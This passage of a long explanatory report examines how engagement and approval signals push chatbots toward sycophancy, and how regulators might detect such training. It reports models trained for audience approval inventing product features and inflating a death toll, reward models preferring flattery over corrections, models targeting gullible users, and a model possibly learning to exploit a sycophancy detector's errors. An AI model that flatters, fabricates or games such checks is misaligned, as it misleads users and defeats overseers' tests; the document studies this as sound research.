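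Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Developers received prompts and results from contests involving their models, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. They also trained models on different amounts of Arena data to measure how much it improved performance. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

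Developers also tuned to the leaderboard by testing many models. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Arena's policy let favored companies publish only their best score. Several of the researchers behind these findings work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had tested private versions as part of the study.

Singh and colleagues measured wins, not sycophancy, so none of this shows that the tuned models became more flattering. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) suggests that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. That is a reasonable suspicion, but Singh and colleagues did not test it in their study of Arena.

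Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. These changes would make the ranking fairer without changing what voters like. A ban on training with approval signals from anyone, including another company's users, would keep the votes out of training, but a developer could still study winning answers and hire writers to imitate their style.

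### Sales and renewals as rewards

A company could also reward its model for business results. A chatbot rewarded whenever a subscriber renews is learning from retention, which is an engagement signal. A sale is less obviously a user signal, but it also reflects how a person responded to what the model wrote. A broad enough definition of user signals could cover both renewals and sales.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model being trained wrote two versions of each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who explained their reactions and chose the version they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the version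 that most of the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience members had thought.

The trained models mostly became slightly more popular. In contests with their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time and Qwen's social media posts about 57.5%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages in which it found each kind, before and after training with the second method. The last column comes from repeating the whole experiment with audience members defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies.

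| Harm | Qwen | Llama | Average relative change with the second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |

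The trained models were instructed to stay truthful, but one claimed in a sales pitch that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou report in their abstract that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's fell on the same task. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, or about one more pitch in 1,024.

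The popularity gains carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Participants did not have to buy or use the product, and El and Zou did not test whether the false claims persuaded them. The researchers note that real users may know enough to penalize fabrications, which could weaken the effect. Populism and misrepresentation rose with both simulated audiences, so the evidence for those two harms is stronger than for the others.

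The experiment did not involve chatbot subscriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about rewarding renewals. But it shows that a developer can reproduce some of the pressure without any customer data, because simulated people chose the winning pitches during training. A ban on user signals would not cover their choices. El and Zou suggest testing for harmful behavior during training and suppressing it, but they warn that individual tests cannot catch every kind.

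### Paid raters

Paid raters are the most obvious replacement for users. But a rater may share the user's mistake, or may choose the agreeable answer because it seems kinder.

For their 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. The effect was small, since no single feature made more than about a 6% difference to an answer's chance of being chosen. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

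A reward model can learn this bias. The one used to train Claude 2 was trained on human judgments of helpfulness. The researchers tested it on 266 common misconceptions, comparing answers that convincingly agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. It scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The model is old, and the test was unusually hard because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

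Crowdworkers who compared the answers that agreed with a misconception to corrections with explanations also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no access to the internet or fact-checking tools, so giving raters more time and letting them look things up should help with factual questions, though less with personal ones such as whether to forgive a brother.

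A developer can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false claim:

corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the claim and 0 if it does not. They derive the smallest λ that keeps training from making such answers more common. In the café example with a weight of 0.3 on approval, flattering answers earned 0.04 more than candid ones, so a penalty of 0.04 would keep the rate of flattery at its original 30%. But the penalty only prevents an increase. If the developer starts from a checkpoint that already flatters too many people, the smallest penalty will preserve that habit, and the developer will need a larger one to reduce it.

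The penalty also depends on a detector that can recognize undeserved agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. For instance, a model might stop saying "you're right" but still omit every reason the user could be wrong.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly have language models judge answers, because a model can read millions of them cheaply. If the judge is a chatbot trained on users' ratings, it can pass on those users' preferences. Judges also tend to score answers from their own model family higher, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). An older chatbot used as a judge might therefore favor new answers that resemble its own, including its flattery. A developer could avoid this by using a judge with no user ratings in its training history, though such a judge may be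 hard to find.

AI judges also have biases with no particular connection to users. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. The written criteria given to a judge can also reward agreement by accident. In an experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

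The team trained a small Llama model under 20 such sets of criteria, and under 20 sets that rewarded the reverse of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. This gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. A model trained with neutral criteria agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasizing these values added only about two points.

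Even that probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. Bad criteria are also easier to fix than biased people, since a developer can read them, delete the line about avoiding corrections and train again. The experiment used no user ratings as rewards, so a ban on user signals would not have affected it.

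### Whether the substitutes are weaker

The same Meta researchers made the closest available comparison between users and other raters. They examined votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, choices by the crowdworkers in Anthropic's dataset, and choices by annotators in five countries for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

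| User's claim | Arena voters | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Averaged over all claims, including those where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than Arena's voters did. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Arena's voters favored agreement far more than the crowdworkers did, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena's voters and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers.

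This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people judge answers to their own prompts less strictly than independent raters would. The comparison is imperfect because the three groups saw different prompts and answers from different models, and Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if the requests were their own. Arena's voters also differ from typical ChatGPT users, since many presumably visit to compare models rather than to get advice. Still, the difference is large, and it appears in the kind of conversation where flattery does the most harm.

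For personal advice, paid annotation therefore seems to create less pressure than users' judgments do, especially when the developer chooses its raters and instructions carefully. AI judges with well-written criteria may create even less, though the evidence comes from one small model. For factual questions, there is little evidence that replacing users with crowdworkers would help.

Teacher models are the main exception. The increase from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3 is among the largest in any of these experiments, and it came from data that no user or paid rater had judged. The percentages measure different behaviors, so the sources can't be ranked precisely. But a developer that stopped using user ratings and then took all its preferred answers from one sycophantic model could easily end up with a worse chatbot.

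The Meta researchers examined people's choices but didn't train a model on them. None of these studies compared a model trained on users' ratings with the same model trained on a substitute, so they can't show how much a ban would achieve.

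## How the pressure returns after training

A company that trains a model without any user signals still has to decide which version to release, what standing instructions to give it and what it should remember about each user. If the company bases these decisions on what brings users back, the chatbot will become more engaging even though no user signal has changed the model's weights.

### Releasing the most popular of ten models

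As a hypothetical example, suppose a company builds ten candidate models without user signals, differing only in ordinary choices such as the mix of training examples. The company tries each one on a sample of users and releases the one with the best retention. If flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.5 among the candidates, a candidate one standard deviation above average in retention will tend to be half a standard deviation above average in flattery.

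If the candidates' retention follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, on average. The released model's expected extra flattery is therefore

0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations.

If the candidate models flatter an average of 30% of people with weak business plans, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the released model will flatter about 33%. Nobody trained it to flatter, and an inspector would find no user ratings in its training data. The table shows how this percentage depends on the company's procedure.

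| Procedure | Expected rate of flattery in the released model |
|---|---|
| Ten candidates, one round | 33.1% |
| Two candidates | 31.1% |
| 100 candidates | 35.0% |
| Ten candidates, with half the variation in measured retention due to chance | 32.2% |
| Ten candidates that differ half as much in flattery, with the same correlation | 31.5% |
| Five rounds of ten, each built from the last winner | 45.4% |

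Repeated rounds make the most difference. Five rounds is realistic, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. But the last row assumes that each new set of candidates varies as much as the first and that the correlation holds. The correlation may weaken, because a model that already flatters nearly half of these users could begin to annoy them.

Noise in retention tests gives little protection against flattery. It makes the company pick the wrong model more often, so selection adds less flattery, but the true gain in retention shrinks by the same proportion. A systematic error could be worse. If users enjoy flattery for a week but tire of it within a month, a seven-day test will favor flattering models more than a test of lasting retention would.

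Making the candidates less varied slows the process without stopping it. With half the variation, ten rounds add as much flattery as five would have. Reducing the differences in flattery specifically helps more. Suppose flattery itself causes the correlation, and the company halves the candidates' differences in flattery but leaves their other differences alone. Those other differences then explain more of the variation in retention, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the extra flattery falls from 3.1 points to about 0.9. A ban on training with ratings could help in this way, because candidates trained with different weights on approval presumably differ more in flattery than candidates trained with none. Penalizing sycophancy in every candidate could help too.

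The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. The version of GPT-4o that won OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025 was both sycophantic and good at bringing users back, but one example isn't enough to establish a correlation.

### The same covariance in selection and training

The geneticist George Price worked out a general equation for how selection changes a population. Its selection term gives the change in the average of a trait z as

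Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is how much each member contributes to the next generation and w̄ is the average of w. When a company releases one model out of ten, w is 1 for that model and 0 for the others, so w̄ is 0.1. The term then equals the released model's flattery minus the average of all ten. Price's full equation adds a second term for changes that occur as the trait passes to the next generation, which is where a sycophancy penalty between rounds would act.

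The same equation describes training. Shapira and colleagues' idealized training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), so setting w to that factor in Price's term gives the exact change in how often the model flatters. When the rewards r vary little relative to the drift penalty β, this change is close to their formula, Cov(r, z)/β. Both during training and in selection afterward, flattery increases if it tends to accompany whatever the company is selecting for. Banning user signals in training removes this covariance from training but not from the later selection.

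Using user signals to choose which model to release has a weaker effect than training on them. Training compares an enormous number of answers and can build up behavior that no earlier version had, whereas developers choosing a release can only pick among the habits the candidates already have. Ten candidates trained without user signals are unlikely to include one that singles out gullible users, as the model in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to do. Selection at deployment therefore probably poses more risk of general flattery than of targeted manipulation.

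### Engagement tests at Meta

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, which they measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them when they did). They tested each of the eight versions launched between August 2024 and April 2025 on live users for seven days. Seven improved on the version before, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

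The team also used user signals to select training examples, through one model that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and another that predicted a thumbs-up. But the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. A ban on user signals in training would therefore have removed the smaller part of the pressure and left the annotators and the live tests in place.

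The live tests guided the choice of training methods as well as models. Changing the reinforcement learning method raised breadth by 1.5%. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6%. A company can thus use engagement to decide how it trains a model without including engagement in the reward.

Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Both changes may be improvements. Nie and colleagues don't list sycophancy among the qualities they monitored, so readers can't tell whether the characters also became more likely to agree with people who were wrong.

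The researchers also found a fault by testing with live users. Version 12 scored unusually well on a reward model, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. They concluded that they had optimized too hard against the reward model, and they set a limit for later versions. They might not have noticed the problem without live users, which is a good reason not to ban such tests altogether.

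### Filtering answers before users see them

A company can also use user signals to select each reply. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, the 2023 study on the Chai platform, a chatbot wrote four possible replies to every message. A reward model trained on users' behavior scored them, and the app sent only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's weights stayed the same. The researchers compared three versions of this filter with the unfiltered chatbot, in groups of at least 10,000 new users.

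| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The choice of engagement signal mattered a good deal, since the filter that lengthened conversations the most gave the smallest gain in retention. The reported margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points. In separate tests, filters trained on more data lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

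These results are mainly of historical interest. The chatbot had 6 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on novels, and much of the gain may have come from discarding nonsensical replies, which current models write less often. The researchers also did not measure flattery. But the arithmetic of selection applies here too. The best of four replies scores about 1.03 standard deviations above average on the filter, so if that score had a correlation of 0.5 with flattery, the filtered replies would be about half a standard deviation more flattering. The filter applies this pressure to every reply, whereas a company chooses a release only a few times a year.

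The Chai filter lengthened conversations about as much on a chatbot fine-tuned by other developers as it did on Chai's own. A company could therefore replace its chatbot with one trained entirely without user signals and keep the old filter. The filter's reward model would fall under a law against training any model on user signals, but not under one limited to training chatbots.

### Prompts and feedback during use

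In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt overnight to make the chatbot less flattering. Another company could test ten prompts every week and keep the one that retains the most users. It could also automate the rewriting. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes methods in which a language model repeatedly revises the instructions based on the results of earlier attempts. One such method outperformed reinforcement learning in some settings.

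Those methods learn from feedback such as a program's output or the result of a check, so it is unclear how well they would learn from retention. Prompts affect a model less than post-training does, but a company can run many more rounds of prompt changes because each round costs little.

Feedback can even act without any decision by the company. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, keeps a record of its actions and their results in its context window, the text a model can take into account when it responds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each step as

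context = previous context + last action + its result,
next action = the model's response to that context.

The guide says this loop has the same structure as reinforcement learning, except that it changes the context rather than the weights. Suppose the café owner asks an agent to run the café's social media account and get more likes. The agent reads the number of likes after each post. If boastful posts do well, its context fills with successful boasts, and its next post will probably be boastful too.

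A user's approval may also influence a chatbot during an ordinary chat. If she thanks it for praise and argues with its criticism, the conversation becomes a record of what she likes to hear, and the chatbot may give her more praise and less criticism. The effect ends when she starts a new conversation, unless the chatbot has memory of earlier ones.

### Memory and personalization

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from each student's conversations, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

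A short profile of the student, like those that memory features store, raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. Invented conversations unrelated to the student also made Llama 15% more agreeable, so some of the effect comes from the longer context rather than from information about the user.

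The way a system stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with giving the model the earlier conversations themselves. Across five models, the memory systems made sycophancy worse, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts worth keeping. A plausible explanation is that this step keeps a user's opinion but drops the discussion that cast doubt on it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalization, includes a related fault, in which the model confirms "memories" of things the user never told it.

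Memory gave the models in these studies more of the user's views to agree with, whatever the company was trying to achieve. The studies did not involve engagement signals, but those signals become relevant if a company chooses how much its chatbot remembers by testing which setting brings people back.

Some psychiatrists worry about the combination of memory and flattery. Marc Augustin, who co-wrote a review of research on AI-related delusions, argues in Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* that mirroring and personalization make people feel they are talking to "someone" rather than a system. In an April 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 36% reported patients who had become dependent on a chatbot. The survey can't show how much memory contributed, because patients who seek treatment are not typical users and chatbots differ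 in many other ways.

### Routing users between models

ChatGPT's router, which OpenAI trains partly on user signals, can change the responses users get even when the models themselves stay the same. OpenAI has also used routing for safety. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it could do so whichever model the user had selected.

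About four months after launching the router, OpenAI removed it for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and made a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, their default. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarizes a report by WIRED, a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users. The router sent more questions to reasoning models, which can take minutes to answer. Without it, ChatGPT also no longer passed these users to a different model when they showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

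The claim about daily users rests on one unnamed source, and OpenAI had another reason to remove the router. Reasoning models are expensive to run, and the router had increased free users' use of them from under 1% to 7%. Users were also apparently avoiding slow answers rather than candid ones. On Chai, a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The episode suggests that an engagement measure can affect whether a safety feature is kept, even when the measure is unrelated to the feature's purpose.

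### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also keep a model in service by demanding it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers asked for it back, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Others made an argument about rights, with one user writing, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to join a protest, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users overall.

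OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), so most people could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for 641 days and the default model for 451 of them.

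The protest affected other models too. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. It did not say whether it used the feedback in training, in system prompts or only to decide what to build. A ban on training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not stop a company from reading complaints and making its next model warmer.

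Attachment can act as a form of selection, because a model that people grow fond of is harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies may keep such models longer than is technically optimal, and suggests that regulators have the best chance to act before many people are attached. Attachment delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months. Some of the users who objected had built their work around the model, and would have had reason to object even if it had been perfectly candid.

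### Whether users may choose what they like

Defenders of user choice can reply that adults are entitled to a chatbot they enjoy. People choose friends and newspapers partly for being agreeable, and nobody calls for regulation to prevent it. A woman who wants encouragement after a bad year may know her own needs better than the designers of a sycophancy test do. OpenAI appeals to this idea when it writes of "treating adults like adults", and it lets users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth.

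This reply is convincing for settings that users control, because the user knows she is making a choice and it affects only her own conversations. It is much less convincing for a release decision based on retention. People in an A/B test don't know that their return visits count toward the decision, and the result applies to everyone, including those who would have preferred a blunter model.

What the user thinks she is choosing also matters. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate sycophantic advice more highly, so someone who wants the best advice may pick a chatbot that gives worse advice. Companies can avoid some of this conflict by letting users choose the tone without changing the substance, so that a friendly chatbot can still tell the café owner that her figures don't add up.

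Even free choice between models changes how much flattery users encounter on average. Suppose a company offers one model that flatters 20% of people with weak plans and another that flatters 40%, and users are evenly divided between them at first. If the more flattering model's share of users grows to 60%, the average rate of flattery rises from 30% to 32% without any change to either model. People who think users understand what they are choosing will see no problem in this, but those who think users mistake flattery for quality will want at least a limit on how flattering the second model can be.

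### Rules aimed at selection

Lawmakers could bar companies from considering engagement when they decide what to release. That would remove the pressure in the example of the ten models, but companies would also lose useful warnings. People stop returning to a chatbot that is slow or broken, for example, and Meta's live tests exposed the problem with its twelfth version.

A narrower rule would let a company reject a model for poor engagement but not choose one for good engagement. Suppose the company in the example discards the candidate with the worst retention and picks among the other nine on unrelated grounds, such as how often they complete users' tasks. The expected extra flattery falls from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.77/9, or about 0.09, and the company still gets most of the benefit of using low retention as a warning sign.

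The minimum engagement level should stay fixed, because if each model must match the engagement of the one before, every popular release raises the standard for the next. Han and colleagues' proposal to block releases that would reduce heart reactions carries this risk. A company could also formally satisfy the rule while its managers chose the most engaging model and gave other reasons.

OpenAI has promised a sycophancy test that can block a release, which addresses flattery directly. Anthropic already had a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In the example, suppose a perfectly accurate test rejects any candidate that flatters more than 34% of people with weak plans, which would be about one candidate in six. If the company released the remaining candidate with the best retention, that model would flatter about 31%, compared with 33% without the test.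 If the limit were 30%, the released model would flatter about 28%. Probably the greatest advantage of a fixed limit is that it stops flattery from building up over repeated rounds.

Real tests miss some flattery, and choosing by retention will favor whatever they miss. A model that becomes sycophantic only late in a long conversation can pass a test made of single questions. Jain and colleagues warn that tests without context may significantly underestimate sycophancy in real use. A company would need to run the test with memory switched on and repeat it after changing the system prompt, the memory or the router. It can also study actual conversations. Anthropic sampled a million of them in March and April 2026, found that Claude was most often sycophantic about relationships, and used the findings in training. According to Hindustan Times, it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic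 half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

Limits on memory, like the default for children in Adam's Law, have some experimental support, but the effect depends heavily on the model. In Jain and colleagues' tests, switching memory off would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably less agreeable but would have changed GPT-5.1 little. It would also remove benefits, since a chatbot without access to earlier conversations can't detect that a user is getting worse. The results in *Recalling Too Well* suggest limiting only the profiles that a system extracts from conversations, so that users could still reopen the conversations. For adults, a rule could instead require the company to test its chatbot with memory on and off, and to fix any large difference before release.

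## Whether outsiders can check which signals were used

A company could promise not to train on thumbs-up ratings, or not to choose releases based on how often users return, and then break the promise without any obvious change in its chatbot. To confirm that the company did not use a signal at all, a checker has to establish that it was absent from the training data, the reward model and the launch decision.

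These are separate claims, and proving one does little to prove the others. A chatbot's training data may contain no ratings even though a reward model trained on ratings scored every answer. Even if neither the data nor the reward model used engagement or approval signals, the company may have released whichever version brought the most users back. With OpenAI's April 2025 update, user ratings were part of the reward and, according to employees, return visits influenced the decision to launch. Someone who inspected only the conversations in the training set could have missed both.

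### What a chatbot's answers can reveal

Outsiders can most easily test a model's behavior. They can give a chatbot flawed business plans and count how often it flatters the user, but the count doesn't show what caused the flattery. The open model OLMo 3 learned much of its sycophancy from answers that no user had rated, so a high count is a reason to investigate but not proof that a developer trained on user ratings. Developers can also train on ratings and offset the effect with a penalty for sycophancy, so a low count doesn't show that the developer left ratings out of training.

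Membership inference is a way to look for evidence that a model was trained on particular examples. A model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar new text. If a user suspects that a company trained a model on her chats, a tester can check whether the model predicts them unusually well.

According to research reviewed in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), tests for whether a model was trained on particular texts are often ineffective on large models trained on web-scale text. Apparent successes often came from some other difference between the suspected training texts and the comparison texts. For example, if the suspected chats date from 2024 and the comparison chats from 2026, the model may predict the older ones better just because other training data covered the events they mention.

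Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, leaves clearer traces, partly because developers often train on the same examples several times. The same paper cites studies that consistently found fine-tuned models more vulnerable to membership inference. Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, so a tester is more likely to detect a chat that the company trained the model to imitate.

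A related method, dataset inference, pools many weak traces. The tester compares thousands of chats from one source with thousands that the company can't have used. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a mismatch between the two sets, which biases every comparison in the same direction.

Both methods are badly suited to detecting the use of ratings. A thumbs-up is not text that the chatbot learns to predict. If a company uses ratings to train a reward model, the rated conversations are part of that model's training data, and the chatbot receives only scores for its own new answers. The tester would need access to the reward model, which a company has little reason to provide. Finding a chat in the training data would not show that a company broke a rule on ratings, because the major providers openly train on many consumer chats.

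### Planting a marker

Testers can avoid some of these problems by creating the signal themselves. Suppose a regulator opens test accounts and asks a chatbot about household repairs, and about 1% of the answers end with "happy tinkering". The testers give a thumbs-up to answers with the phrase and a thumbs-down to the rest. If the company trains on ratings, the chatbot's next version should use the phrase more often.

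To detect a rise from a rate of p1 to a rate of p2, the testers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

answers from each version. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700, which a simple program could collect.

A phrase can also become more common for unrelated reasons. The testers should list 20 similar phrases, choose one at random to reward, and use the other 19 as controls. If ratings have no effect, the rewarded phrase has a 1 in 20 chance of increasing the most in frequency. The testers should count the phrases in chats from new accounts, because memory could carry the rewarded phrase over from earlier chats.

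Producing a rise that large is harder. Suppose 50 test accounts each give a thumbs-up to five answers containing the phrase every week for four weeks, for a total of 1,000. Each account would have to ask about 500 questions a week to see the phrase that often. If the company receives 30 million ratings in that time and trains its reward model on a random million of them, the sample will include about 33 of the testers' ratings. If 1% of the sampled ratings concern household repairs, about 100 will be ordinary users' ratings of answers with the phrase. If 80 of those are thumbs-up, the testers raise the phrase's approval from 80% to about 85%.

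With a weight of 0.1 on approval, the phrase then earns an extra 0.005 in reward. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with the same strength of training as in the earlier example (β = 0.5), the phrase's rate rises from 1% to about 1.01%. The testers would need more than 15 million answers from each version to detect this increase. If training were ten times as strong, the rate would reach about 1.1%, and the testers would need about 160,000 answers from each version.

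The test assumes that the reward model learns something about a phrase that appears in only 133 of its million examples. The company may also discard ratings from accounts that behave oddly, which is a sensible defense against manipulation. Using more accounts would put the phrase in more examples but make the test easier to spot.

In a marker test, a large rise in the model's use of a randomly chosen phrase would therefore be strong evidence that the company trained on ratings, whatever it had declared, but the absence of a rise would prove very little. Testers could also test for training on return visits by coming back the next day only if they had seen the phrase, but that signal would be even fainter. Neither test would detect a company that used ratings or return visits only to choose which model to launch.

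### Records inside the company

An inspector with access to the company's systems can look for the signal directly. The most useful sources are probably data lineage records, reward code and access logs.

A lineage record lists where a dataset came from, how the company processed it, and which models learned from it. An inspector could start with the database of thumbs ratings and follow every copy forward, or start with the released model and work backward. She would have to include old reward models and teacher models, since both can pass on users' preferences without passing on the ratings. Keeping complete records takes continuous engineering work, and they include only what the company's systems recorded. If an engineer copies some ratings into an unlabeled file, the inspector can't use the records to trace them further.

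Reward code lists the scores that the company combines and the weight of each. The code for the April update would probably have shown the new reward based on thumbs ratings. But the code may identify a reward model only by a name such as "quality_v7", and the inspector then has to find out what data the company trained that model on. She also has to confirm from the training logs that the company ran the code it showed her.

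Access logs are better suited to proving that a company did not train on user ratings. If all the ratings are in one database and no training job has ever read it, the company did not train on them, unless someone made a copy. A company could make this easier to check by storing ratings where its training systems have no permission to read them. An inspector could then examine one set of permissions instead of hundreds of training runs. This would mainly inconvenience staff who use ratings to diagnose faults, such as broken spreadsheet formulas, because they would need a separate way to pass on what they found.

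The launch decision is the hardest to verify. An inspector can check logs to see who opened the results of an A/B test, and can read the official reasons for a release in a launch memo, but can't tell from either why a manager actually approved it. The inspector could be more confident that retention didn't influence the decision if the logs showed that the people making it had never opened the retention figures.

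### Proof of training data

A dishonest company could falsify its records, and computer scientists have looked for ways to make this difficult. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. The developer hands over its data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. The verifier then checks the following:

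1. Data order. The developer must use a digital fingerprint of the dataset to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the entire order, so the developer can't later invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. Memorization. For a while, a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer claims to have used just before saving it.
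3. Repetition. The verifier repeats the training between selected checkpoints and compares the results.

If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the checks on order and memorization take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating parts of the training takes more computing and requires similar hardware.

The procedure is weakest at detecting hidden additions, such as users' ratings secretly mixed in by a company that declared only its paid annotators' judgments. The memorization check can't detect data that the verifier doesn't have. In experiments with GPT-2, a small older model, repeating part of the training did expose additions, including one of 5% from a different source. But the verifier has to repeat the right part, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few parts could go undetected.

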